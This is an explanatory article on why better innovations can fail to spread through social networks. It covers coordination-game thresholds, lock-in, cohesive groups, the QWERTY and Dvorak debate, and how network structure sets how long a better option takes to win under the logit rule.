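# Why better innovations spread or stall on social networks, and why unpopular norms persist

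## Adoption as a coordination game on a network

In social science, an innovation is any new technology, practice or custom that people can adopt in place of an existing one. Some innovations benefit a person who adopts them alone. For example, a farmer with better seed gets a better harvest whatever the neighbours plant. Others benefit a person only if other people adopt them too, and these can stall even when everybody would gain from the change. Economists, mathematicians and engineers study this second kind with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

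Messaging services are an example. Taş, Wiewiorra and Liebe (2023), in *Interoperability for number-independent interpersonal communications services under the DMA*, surveyed 2,826 people in Germany in November 2023, when nobody could send a message from WhatsApp to a rival service such as Signal. In the four weeks before the survey, 88% had used WhatsApp, and about half regarded it as their most important means of communication. Someone who thinks Signal is the better program gains little from using it while all of their friends are on WhatsApp, even if each of those friends also thinks Signal is better.

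Spelling works similarly. A writer who prefers "behavior" to "behaviour" still has to consider editors and readers who expect the other form. Such conventions do change. Queen Mary University of London's *Study identifies how social norms change* describes research that used millions of digitised books to examine 2,541 shifts of this sort in English and Spanish over two centuries.

The need to match other people is only one reason why good ideas spread slowly. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, gives two more: people may not yet know that the new option is better, and its first version may work badly until somebody improves it. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, similarly distinguish between learning from other people's choices and benefiting directly from making the same choice. Iowa farmers learned about hybrid corn from their neighbours'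 experience before trying it, while buyers of the first fax machines needed other people to have one too. The models that follow leave out learning about quality and assume that the innovation is better for everyone once everyone has it.

### What "evolutionary" means

These models belong to evolutionary game theory, which began in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces it to R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 explained why many species have about as many males as females even though most of the males never mate. Social scientists use the same mathematics, but by "evolution" they usually mean cultural change in beliefs and norms, not genetic change.

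Classical game theory looks for combinations of choices that would be stable and assumes that players do not reconsider. In evolutionary game theory, as Ye, Zino and Cao (2026) describe it in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, people play the same game repeatedly and revise their choices from time to time. The usual assumption is that one person, picked at random, revises at each step while everyone else carries on as before.

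People in Young's model choose based on what their contacts are doing now, without considering what those contacts might do later. Young acknowledges that a forward-looking person might adopt early in the hope that others will follow, but leaves that case out because it would make the model much more complicated.

### The network, the payoffs and the threshold

The network consists of people and the links between pairs who deal with each other. A person's contacts are the people they are linked to, and their degree is the number of contacts they have. Each person chooses either the status quo (−1) or the innovation (+1), then plays a coordination game with each contact. A coordination game rewards two players for choosing the same action. The table gives a person's payoff from one contact.

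| | Contact keeps the status quo | Contact has adopted the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| **Person keeps the status quo** | 1 | 0 |
| **Person adopts the innovation** | 0 | 1 + α |

The symbol α (alpha) is the innovation's advantage over the status quo. If α = 0.5, matching on the innovation is worth 50% more than matching on the status quo. In Young's example of a business deal, the status quo is a handshake and the innovation is a written contract with a witness. Two people who both want a contract do better than two who both rely on a handshake, but if one insists on a contract and the other thinks a handshake should be enough, there is no deal and both get nothing.

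In the model, a person has to use the same action with all contacts, which describes spelling fairly well and messaging less well. The Germans whom Taş and colleagues surveyed used an average of 3.5 online messaging and calling services each, not counting e-mail and the telephone, so many of them could try a new one without giving up the old. Where people can do that, the model overstates what they lose by adopting.

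The payoffs lead directly to a rule for when to adopt. Let p be the share of a person's contacts who have adopted. Averaged over all contacts, the innovation pays (1 + α)p, because it earns 1 + α with each adopter and nothing with anyone else. The status quo pays 1 − p. Adopting is the better choice when

(1 + α)p > 1 − p.

Adding p to both sides gives (2 + α)p > 1, and so

p > 1 / (2 + α).

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold. With no advantage (α = 0) it is one half, so the person follows the majority. With α = 1 it falls to a third. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two matching payoffs, so Easley and Kleinberg's payoffs of 3 and 2 give the same threshold as α = 0.5, two fifths.

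A person with eight contacts and α = 0.5 has a threshold of 1/2.5, or 40%. Since 40% of eight is 3.2, three adopters are too few and four are enough. With three adopters, the innovation yields 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 against 5 for the status quo, and with four it yields 6 against 4. Because contacts come in whole numbers, a small improvement in the innovation may not change how many adopters this person needs. Three would be enough only if α rose above two thirds.

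The two choices can also tie. When α = 0.5, a person with five contacts, two of whom have adopted, earns 3 either way. Modellers break such ties by convention. Easley and Kleinberg have the person adopt, while Ye and colleagues have them keep their current choice.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is the action that gives a person the highest payoff, given what everyone else is doing. In this game, that means adopting above the threshold and keeping the status quo below it. A Nash equilibrium is a state of the population in which everyone's action is a best response, so nobody gains by switching alone.

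Two such states always exist. If everyone keeps the status quo, each person averages 1 and would get 0 by adopting alone. If everyone has adopted, each person averages 1 + α and would get 0 by going back alone. Everyone is better off in the second state, but the first is also an equilibrium because equilibrium requires only that no one can gain by changing alone. The model has no step in which people can move together.

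Mixed states can also be equilibria, depending on who is linked to whom. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives an example with six people and payoffs equivalent to α = 0.5. One person in the middle has three contacts. One of those contacts has no other links, and each of the other two forms a pair with one further person. The game has exactly four equilibria. Two are uniform, and in the other two, one pair has adopted and the other four people have not. The member of the adopting pair who is linked to the middle person sees one adopter among two contacts, which is 50%, and keeps the innovation. The middle person sees one adopter among three, which is 33%, and doesn't adopt.

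If both pairs adopt, two of the middle person's three neighbors have adopted, so the middle person switches and the last person follows. Even in a network of six people, the spread of an innovation can depend on where its first users are.

### The logit rule

Real people make mistakes, experiment and have reasons that a payoff table leaves out. The logit rule allows for this by turning the best response into a probability. Write π₊ for a person's payoff from the innovation and π₋ for the payoff from the status quo. A person who revises adopts the innovation with probability

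exp(βπ₊) / [exp(βπ₊) + exp(βπ₋)],

and otherwise takes the status quo. The symbol β (beta) stands for rationality. As Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, put it, β runs from random behaviour at zero to exact best response as it grows without limit. Lawrence Blume brought the rule into the study of games in the 1990s, and economists had already used the same formula to model choices between products or modes of travel.

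The odds of adopting depend only on the difference between the two payoffs multiplied by β, so a mistake that loses a lot of payoff is much rarer than one that loses little. The next table applies the rule to the person with eight contacts and α = 0.5, for two values of β.

| Adopters among eight contacts | Average payoff, innovation | Average payoff, status quo | Chance of adopting, β = 5 | Chance of adopting, β = 20 |
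|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7% | 2 in a billion |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 3% | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 13% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 42% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 78% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 94% | 99.999% |

Even at β = 20, a person just short of the threshold adopts about one time in five, while a person with no adopting contacts practically never does. Under a rival rule, which Young also describes, people choose at random with a small fixed probability, however much payoff they lose by a mistake. Experiments can test which rule is closer to human behaviour.

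β is hard to compare between papers because some add up the payoffs from all contacts and others average them. Young adds them up, while the table above averages them, as do Zino, Ye and Cao (2021) in *A two-layer model for coevolving opinion dynamics and collective decision-making*. Both methods give the same threshold but different probabilities of adopting. With four contacts, none of whom has adopted, and β = 1, the chance of adopting is 1.8% if payoffs are added up and 27% if they are averaged. With eight contacts, a β of 20 on averaged payoffs is equivalent to 2.5 on summed ones. The choice also affects results. Wang and colleagues, who add payoffs up, found that when everyone has the same number of contacts, the β that guarantees reliable coordination is inversely proportional to that number. Averaging would largely cancel this effect.

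### Four kinds of network

Researchers seldom have a complete map of who influences whom, so they test their models on artificial networks. Zino and colleagues generate four standard types:

- In a random regular network everyone has the same number of contacts, and chance decides who they are.
- In an Erdős–Rényi network a fixed number of links fall between random pairs of people, so that some end up with a few more contacts than others.
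- A Watts–Strogatz small-world network starts as a ring in which each person has links to their nearest neighbours, and then a fraction of the links (a fifth, in these simulations) move to random people, which leaves tight local clusters with some long-distance ties.
- A Barabási–Albert scale-free network grows one person at a time, and because newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many contacts, a few of them become hubs.

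Zino and colleagues give 200 people an average of eight contacts each in all four types of network, so differences in outcome come from how the links are arranged, not how many there are. The arrangement matters partly because the threshold is a share of a person's contacts. At 40%, a person with four contacts adopts once two of them have, while a hub with 36 contacts needs fifteen.

### Actions, opinions and three outcomes

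So far each person has had only an action, which is what they visibly do and in these models is either −1 or +1. A person can also have an opinion, which is what they privately prefer and comes in degrees. Zino and colleagues put it on a scale from −1 (complete preference for the status quo) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (complete preference for the innovation). Someone with an opinion of +0.8 can still take action −1, like a person who would rather be on Signal but uses WhatsApp. In Zino and colleagues' model, the opinion also counts towards the payoff, which raises or lowers the person's threshold.

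Their simulations start with everyone on the status quo except for a single innovator, who always takes the innovation and always favours it. Comparing the population's average action with its average opinion after a long time, Zino and colleagues found three outcomes:

- A paradigm shift, in which nearly everyone comes to adopt the innovation and to favour it.
- An unpopular norm, in which nearly everyone keeps the status quo although average opinion favours the innovation.
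- A popular disadvantageous norm, in which nearly everyone keeps the worse option and also prefers it.

The innovation could also be in general use while opinion was still against it, but this fourth combination never appeared in their simulations. They suggest that once most people have adopted the innovation, the innovator's influence and the sight of so many adopters both move opinion in its favor.

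## Lock-in: why a better option can fail to spread

In two of the three outcomes that Zino and colleagues found, nearly everyone keeps the status quo. Payoffs can produce that result even without the influence of opinions. A population is locked in when everyone would be better off if all adopted the innovation, but nobody gains by switching alone. This can happen even when most people privately favour it.

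An innovation can also stall for other reasons, and from outside they look much like lock-in. Two questions are enough to distinguish them.

| Why the innovation is not spreading | Would one person gain by switching alone? | Would everyone gain if all switched? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | No | Yes |
| Ignorance | Yes, but people do not know it | Yes |
| High cost | No | No |
| Delay | Yes, and people are gradually doing so | Yes |

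Of the other reasons an innovation can stall, the effort of learning it is the easiest to confuse with lock-in. Suppose this effort lowers each person's average payoff by k over the time they will use the innovation, and that if everyone adopts, each person's average payoff rises by α before subtracting k. If k is larger than α, people are right not to switch, even if they would have chosen the innovation when starting from scratch. If k is smaller than α and still nobody switches, the population is locked in.

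It is hard to tell from adoption figures whether a better option is locked out or only delayed. According to Young, norms tend to change slowly and fitfully at first and speed up only after a critical threshold, so a flat curve in the early years is consistent with either explanation. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a history of the typewriter keyboard, note that many arrangements that look stuck are just changing slowly.

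Small incentives don't end lock-in, because the first person to adopt loses the whole payoff from matching others. A subsidy has to be worth more than that payoff before anyone switches.

### Cohesive groups

A group can stay on the status quo while the people around it adopt an innovation, if its members deal mostly with each other. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, gave the exact condition in terms of the group's cohesion. He calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their contacts inside the group. Cohesion therefore depends on the member with the largest share of outside contacts. If nine people have all their contacts inside the group and a tenth has only half, the group is ½-cohesive.

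Since the adoption threshold is 1/(2 + α), a person keeps the status quo as long as the share of contacts who have also kept it is at least

1 − 1/(2 + α) = (1 + α)/(2 + α).

If every member of a group has at least this share of their contacts inside it, the group never switches under best response, whatever outsiders do. The first member to switch would have to do so while all their contacts inside the group were still on the status quo, and those contacts are enough to make staying the better choice.

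The required share is 60% for α = 0.5, 67% for α = 1 and 80% for α = 3, so only a tightly knit group can hold out against a much better innovation. According to Ye and colleagues, a group of adopters can keep the innovation if each has at least 1/(2 + α) of their contacts inside the group, which is only 40% for α = 0.5. A pair in Neary's six-person network is ½-cohesive, so it can keep the innovation on its own but cannot keep the status quo once the middle person has adopted.

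Another small example is two triangles joined by a single link. Ana, Ben and Cleo all know each other, as do Dan, Eva and Finn, and Cleo also knows Dan. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have adopted the innovation and the others have not. Ana, Ben, Eva and Finn match all their contacts, so they have no reason to change. Two of Cleo's three contacts have adopted, so Cleo keeps the innovation if 2/3 is at least 1/(2 + α), which means α ≥ −1/2. One of Dan's three contacts has adopted, so Dan keeps the status quo if 1/3 is at most 1/(2 + α), which means α ≤ 1. The split is therefore an equilibrium only when α is between −1/2 and 1. No other split except its mirror image is an equilibrium for any α.

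With α = 0.5 and payoffs summed over neighbors, Dan earns 2 by staying and would earn 1.5 by switching alone. If Eva and Finn switched with him, he would earn 4.5 and they would each earn 3 instead of 2. If α is above 1, Dan switches on his own, and Eva and Finn follow. If α is below −1/2, Cleo gives up the innovation, and then Ana and Ben do too. So a small group can also preserve an option that is worse than the one around it. For example, an innovation worth 40% less than the status quo would survive in the first triangle.

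Morris's main question was when an action can spread by best response from a finite group to an infinite population. The contagion threshold of a network is the highest adoption threshold at which this is possible. The last column of the table shows the advantage an innovation needs to spread, derived from his results.

| Network | Contagion threshold | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| A line, each person linked to the two people beside them | 1/2 | α above 0 |
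| A square grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 | α above 2 |
| The same grid with diagonal neighbours, eight each | 3/8 | α above 2/3 |
| A hierarchy, three subordinates each | 1/4 | α above 2 |
| A chain of ten-person villages, where everyone knows their whole village and one person in each of the two next villages | 1/11 | α above 9 |

In the villages, a person with a contact in an adopting village has one adopter among eleven contacts, so they will switch only if matching on the innovation is worth more than ten times as much as matching on the status quo. On the grid, the innovation spreads more easily with eight neighbours than with four because people's circles overlap more. Morris explains that an action that spreads fast at first reaches people who have few ties to each other, and it stops there because each of them sees too few adopters.

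He also warns against relying on any particular geometry. For example, adding diagonal neighbours to the grid cuts the required advantage by two thirds. The threshold can also depend on where the first adopters are. Work by In Ho Lee and Ákos Valentinyi suggests that if they are scattered at random over the whole network instead of grouped together, the threshold on the four-neighbour grid rises to 1/2. In the chain of villages it stays at 1/11. All of this assumes that people never make mistakes. If they sometimes deviate at random, even a tight group eventually switches, and the question is how long that takes.

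### Better for everyone, or safer when unsure

Game theorists distinguish two ways in which one equilibrium can be better than another. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if everyone earns more in it. It is risk dominant, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, if its action is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either action. In a two-action game, risk dominance means that the action's threshold is below one half.

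In the basic game, the innovation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant whenever α is above zero, because the share of contacts who must adopt before adopting becomes the better choice, 1/(2 + α), is then below one half. Someone who knew nothing about their contacts' habits would adopt. Lock-in arises only because people can see that everyone is using the status quo.

In this game, innovators who fail to match a contact lose only the benefit of matching. In Young's example of the written contract, the other party might also take the request for a witness as an insult. Let c be the penalty an adopter bears for each contact who has not adopted.

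| | Contact keeps the status quo | Contact has adopted the innovation |
|---|---|---|
| **Person keeps the status quo** | 1 | 0 |
| **Person adopts the innovation** | −c | 1 + α |

With a share p of adopters among their contacts, a person is better off adopting when

(1 + α)p − c(1 − p) > 1 − p.

Moving the cost to the right gives (1 + α)p > (1 + c)(1 − p), and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (1 + c)/(2 + α + c).

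This threshold is above one half when 2(1 + c) > 2 + α + c, which simplifies to c > α. Once the mismatch cost exceeds the advantage, the status quo is the safer choice. The innovation is still payoff dominant, because nobody incurs c when everyone has adopted. The next table keeps α at 0.5, so each person's payoff from universal adoption is 1.5 in every row.

| Mismatch cost c | Adoption threshold | Adopters needed among eight contacts | Share of contacts inside a group that keeps it on the status quo |
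|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 5 | 43% |
| 2 | 67% | 6 | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 7 | 20% |

Morris's general formula gives the same result. In it, the threshold depends only on what a person loses by being the odd one out. Someone who abandons the status quo while everyone else keeps it loses 1 + c per contact, and someone who abandons the innovation while everyone else uses it loses 1 + α. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two.

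The stag hunt is the usual illustration. Two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3. Catching a stag takes both hunters, and each gets half, worth 4. A hunter who goes after stag alone gets nothing. Both do better if both hunt stag, but a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter joins in is above 3/4. The game differs slightly from the table above, because a hare hunter earns the same whatever the other does, but α = 1/3 and c = 3 produce the same threshold.

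Morris proved that no network has a contagion threshold above one half. So if the mismatch cost c is larger than α, the innovation cannot spread by best response from a finite group through an infinite population, however contacts are arranged. But the status quo can spread back. On a line of adopters, two neighbours who return to it are enough to bring everyone else back, one after another.

### Increasing returns

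These games start with everyone already on the status quo. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) modeled how a population settles on one technology in the first place, when two new ones compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, choose technology A or B, and keep it for good. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Returns are increasing, which means that each adoption makes a technology worth more to the next person, for example because its makers learn from experience.

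Suppose the first type values A at 10 and B at 8 before anyone has adopted, the second type has these values reversed, and each adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's value. People who prefer A will then choose B only if B is ahead by more than 20 adopters. Until one technology is that far ahead, everyone follows their own preference, and the difference in adopters is equally likely to go up or down by one with each choice. Eventually one technology leads by 21, and from then on both types choose it and its lead only grows. Reaching that lead takes 441 choices on average, and each technology is equally likely to win.

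The better technology does not always win. Suppose everyone values technology A at 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and technology B at 8 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20 to the next person, but B would have been worth 38 if the same 100 people had chosen it. By then, a small subsidy for B will not help, because B is still worth only 8. With diminishing returns, where each adoption makes a technology less attractive, neither can take over the market, and in the symmetric case each ends up with half.

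In Arthur's model, people can't switch technologies once they have chosen, so lock-in works through newcomers. It also depends on returns that keep rising; if they level off, both technologies can survive. Nobody in the model owns a technology, so no firm can cut its price or pay for training to overtake a rival. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), became one of the two standard references on the subject.

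### The QWERTY dispute

The other is David (1985), *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, which gave economists their favourite example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners arranged the keys of their typewriter by trial and error, largely to stop its typebars (the metal arms that carry the letters) from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon appeared with other layouts. The home row of one, the "Ideal" keyboard, had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

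David's explanation has three parts. A typewriter was useful to an office only if typists knew its layout. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned QWERTY, which made the machines still more useful. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could cheaply change the layout of their machines, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. In terms of the coordination game, typists and employers were each other's contacts, and neither gained by switching first.

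That explains why a standard emerged, but doesn't show that it was a bad one. As evidence that QWERTY was inferior, David relied mostly on the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s reportedly showed that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". Arthur likewise called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" for modern touch-typing.

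Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disagreed, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. They retold their case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute in 83 hours, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists given further training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. By Liebowitz and Margolis's calculation, averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also cite a later researcher, Earle Strong, who reported that Dvorak, the owner of the keyboard's patent, had run the experiment himself.

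Strong ran his own trial for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 four-hour days of training to get back to their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Two smaller studies had results in between. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours on Dvorak than they had been on QWERTY, and at Oregon State University in 1978, typists reached 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study had a comparison group that spent the same extra hours practicing on QWERTY.

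The Navy result is too flawed to support David's claim. Strong's trial was small but is better evidence, and it suggests that retraining existing typists was not worth the cost. It does not show whether people who learned the Dvorak layout from the beginning would type faster. Dvorak's published comparisons of beginners do not settle this either, because they compared pupils at a university's laboratory school with pupils at ordinary high schools, with different tests and different lesson times.

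Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if retraining typists really paid for itself in ten days, the return would be over 2,000% a year, and employers with large typing pools would hardly have ignored it. David had already pointed out that typists can take their skill to another firm, so no single employer has much incentive to pay for the training, and that the wartime Navy ran the experiment. His argument is sound for modest gains, but it's hard to believe when an employer would recover the cost in two weeks.

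To prove lock-in, researchers would have to establish both parts of the definition. To show that the alternative is better for everyone, they would need to randomly assign beginners to the two layouts, train them equally until their speeds levelled off, and find a gain large enough to justify converting. To show that nobody gains by switching alone, they would need evidence that typists who would benefit from the other layout stay with QWERTY because of what other people use.

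Computers make the second part doubtful today. In 1985 David noted that the Apple IIc had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, but he doubted that many people would use it. Liebowitz and Margolis also note that few people reprogram their computer keyboards, even though it costs almost nothing. Someone with their own computer can switch to Dvorak without anyone else changing. If they still prefer QWERTY, the likely reasons are that the gain is small or that relearning takes too long, and both belong under high cost in the first table in this part.

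Later research has looked mostly at where QWERTY came from. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay tested how well different layouts would have prevented jams on an 1896 Remington, whose neighbouring typebars tended to jam when used in quick succession. He counted how often letters on neighbouring typebars occur together in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and found 158 cases with QWERTY (about one every 860 words), 5,099 with Dvorak and 9,649 with an alphabetical layout. Galbraith and Kay went through some 600 documents from the inventors' circle and found that typing speed was a constant concern, which contradicts the popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down.

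So QWERTY was a good design for the machine it was made for, and its early success was less of an accident than David suggested. It could still have become locked in later. Arthur thought real cases of lock-in most often involve a technology that people adopt for good reasons and then cannot leave once conditions change, and keyboards stopped using typebars long ago. Kay's counts of jamming don't show how fast people type on a modern keyboard.

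The argument has lasted partly because it came to be about government. If markets often settle on inferior standards, the case for intervention is stronger, and *Reason* magazine complained that lawyers were already using the QWERTY example against Microsoft. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the policy implications were subtler than his critics assumed.

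Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a clearer case of the coordination problem. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new railways have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another, and existing railways are reluctant to convert unless their neighbours do too. A railway that changes alone can no longer run its trains onto the next line. Arthur considered the British gauge too narrow, but showing that Britain is locked in would also require showing that a wider gauge is worth the cost of rebuilding the track.

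## How long a better option takes to win

Under best response, a locked-in population stays on the status quo forever. Under the logit rule, people occasionally adopt the better option even though it lowers their payoff, and if enough do so at about the same time, adopting becomes the better choice for the rest. This is certain to happen eventually, but the wait can range from a few weeks to longer than the age of the universe, depending on the size of the advantage, how often people deviate from best response, and who interacts with whom.

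### Why the innovation wins in the long run

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and independently Young, published the basic argument in 1993. Suppose ten people all deal with each other and α = 0.5, so each has nine contacts and a threshold of 40%. Everyone revises at once, and each person makes a mistake one time in a hundred. If four people adopt by mistake, the other six each see four adopters among their nine contacts and switch, and two rounds later all ten have adopted. To return to the status quo, seven people would have to abandon the innovation by mistake in the same round, because four remaining adopters would be enough to bring everyone back to it. Seven mistakes in the same round are more than a million times rarer than four, so the population spends more than a million times as long on the innovation as on the status quo.

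This ratio grows as mistakes become rarer. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the error rate goes to zero. Here only universal adoption is stochastically stable. But mistakes favour the risk-dominant option, which need not be the better one. If c, the loss from a mismatch, is larger than α, then by the same counting the population ends up on the status quo, even though everyone would be better off with the innovation.

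Even if the better option wins in the long run, the wait may be too long to matter. With 100 people instead of ten, 40 have to make a mistake in the same round for the group to switch. At an error rate of one in a hundred, the chance of that is about one in 10^52.

Lawrence Blume found a more exact description for the logit rule. It uses a quantity called the potential, which is a score for the whole population. Each link between two people on the status quo counts 1, each link between two adopters counts 1 + α, and a link between an adopter and a non-adopter counts nothing. When one person switches, the potential changes by exactly as much as that person's own payoff, added up over all contacts. Blume showed that if people revise one at a time, the long-run share of time in each state is proportional to

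exp(β × potential).

The two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total. With α = 0.5, the potential is 7 if everyone keeps the status quo, 7.5 if one triangle has adopted and 10.5 if everyone has. At β = 2, universal adoption is therefore about 1,100 times (e^7) as common as the universal status quo. In one of Zino and colleagues' networks, with 200 people and 800 links, the potentials of these two states differ by 400, so universal adoption is more than 10^173 times as common even at β = 1.

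But to get from one state to the other, the population has to pass through states with lower potential than the one it starts from. If 100 people all deal with each other, the potential starts at 4,950, falls to 2,940 when 40 have adopted, and then rises. The deeper this drop is, the longer the population takes to get past it.

### When everyone deals with everyone

A large population without any network structure is the easiest case to calculate. Let x be the share of people who have adopted. The innovation's average payoff minus that of the status quo is then (1 + α)x − (1 − x), or (2 + α)x − 1. Putting this into the logit rule gives the probability that a person who revises will adopt:

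F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β((2 + α)x − 1))).

A person who revises their choice is an adopter with probability x before revising and F(x) afterwards, so adoption rises when F(x) is greater than x and falls when it is smaller.

The error rate is the chance that someone adopts when nobody else has. At x = 0 the formula becomes 1/(1 + e^β), so an error rate of 5% requires e^β = 19, which gives β = ln 19, or about 2.94. The table gives F(x) at this β for a moderate and a large advantage.

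| Share who have adopted, x | F(x), α = 0.5 | F(x), α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 12.9% |
| 15% | 13.7% | 19.8% |
| 20% | 18.7% | 29.2% |
| 25% | 24.9% | 40.9% |
| 30% | 32.4% | 53.7% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 67.6% | 90.1% |

With α = 0.5, adoption climbs from zero and stops just below 10%, where F(x) equals x. If chance pushes it to 15% or 20%, it falls back. It keeps rising, to nearly 99%, only if it passes a tipping point of about 25%. With α = 1.5, F(x) is greater than x all the way up, so adoption doesn't get stuck at a low level and passes one half after six or seven rounds. A round is the time in which each person revises their choice once on average.

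In a finite population, a run of chance adoptions will eventually carry adoption past the tipping point, whereas an infinite population would stay trapped at 10% forever. A standard approximation for random walks gives an average wait of a few hundred rounds for 200 people and about two million rounds for 1,000. If people reconsider once a week, two million rounds take almost 40,000 years. A state that is bound to end but lasts longer than any period that matters in practice is called metastable.

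### Local contacts

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the speed of change depends heavily on the network. In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, past choices determine which option people use, because switching to another takes too long. If people deal only with a few neighbours, the risk-dominant option can take over within a reasonable time.

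To see why, suppose 1,000 people form a ring and each deals only with the two people beside them, with α = 0.5 and β = 3 on summed payoffs. Someone whose neighbours both keep the status quo adopts only about once in 400 revisions, but among 1,000 people that happens two or three times a round. Each neighbour of this lone adopter now has one adopter out of two neighbours, which is above the 40% threshold, and adopts with a probability of 82% when revising. For about six in ten lone adopters, a neighbour adopts before they switch back. When they revise, people just outside the group then adopt 82% of the time, people at its edges switch back 18% of the time, and people inside almost never do. The group tends to grow until it meets others like it.

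The first adopter lowers the potential by 2, and each additional adopter next to the existing ones raises it by 0.5. So the valley is 2 deep whether the ring has a hundred people or a million, and a larger ring has more people who could be the first adopter.

Young's simulations gave similar results for rings and square grids when each person had four contacts, α = 1 and β = 1. The innovation reached 99% adoption in under 25 rounds, although a person whose contacts never adopted it would take about 54 rounds on average to try it.

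### Why long-distance links slow the change

Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, worked out how long it takes everyone to adopt on many kinds of network. They assumed the worst possible starting point and considered the limit where mistakes become extremely rare. The time grows roughly as the exponential of β times the depth of the deepest valley, so the effect of population size on the wait depends on how that depth changes as the population grows.

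Where people deal only with others who live nearby, or who are close in some other measurable way, the depth has a limit that does not depend on population size. In random regular networks with at least three contacts each, and in scale-free networks, the depth grows in proportion to the population if the advantage is small enough, so the waiting time grows exponentially with population. In small-world networks, the innovation spreads much as it does on a grid if the chance of a long-distance link falls steeply with distance, and much as it does in a random network if that chance falls slowly.

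Diseases, by contrast, reach new places quickly through long-distance links and hubs, because one contact can be enough to infect someone. Montanari and Saberi therefore warn against treating the spread of a technology as "viral".

The reason is how many links lead out of a group of adopters. On a square grid, a block of m by m people has 2m(m − 1) links inside it and 4m leading out. If the whole block adopts, the potential gains α for each link inside and loses 1 for each link leading out. Adopting therefore raises the potential if

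2αm(m − 1) > 4m, or m > 1 + 2/α.

A block of nine people is enough when α = 1.5, but it takes 36 people when α = 0.5 and 484 when α = 0.1. In a large random network where everyone has four contacts, a person's contacts rarely know each other, so a connected group of s people has only about s − 1 links inside it and 2s + 2 leading out. Adopting raises the potential only if α(s − 1) is greater than 2s + 2, which is impossible for a group of any size unless α is above 2.

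Young calls a group autonomous if, as mistakes become rare, its members would use the innovation nearly all the time even if everyone outside always kept the status quo. The block of nine is autonomous when α is above 1. Autonomy is a stricter condition than Morris's cohesion, which only ensures that a group will not abandon the innovation by best response. An autonomous group also adopts the innovation on its own and returns to it after mistakes.

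Young proved that if everyone belongs to an autonomous group no larger than some fixed size, the time an innovation needs to spread does not grow with the population. The same holds if only some people belong to such groups, as long as the innovation can spread from them to everyone else by ordinary best response. He compared two networks, one made of cliques of four and the other a branching tree. In both, everyone had the same number of contacts except a single hub, which was linked to everyone at the outer edge. With α = 2/3 and β = 1, the innovation reached 99% adoption in the network of cliques in under 25 rounds, whatever the population. The cliques adopted first and then led the hub to adopt. In the tree, the waiting time grew without limit as the network got larger.

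These results hold only when rationality (β) is at an intermediate level. If β is very high, nobody tries the innovation, and if β is very low, people choose too erratically to settle on it.

The time also depends strongly on α. In Young's simulations on a grid at β = 1, an innovation with a small advantage took many thousands of rounds to spread, while one with an advantage above 1 took fewer than 20. Young concludes that institutions tend to improve in large jumps, because small improvements take too long to catch on. For a society on this grid to improve by an average of 1% a round, each innovation would need to be at least 40% better than the last. The general argument holds for other grids and values of β, though the exact figures change.

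### Limits that hold for any network

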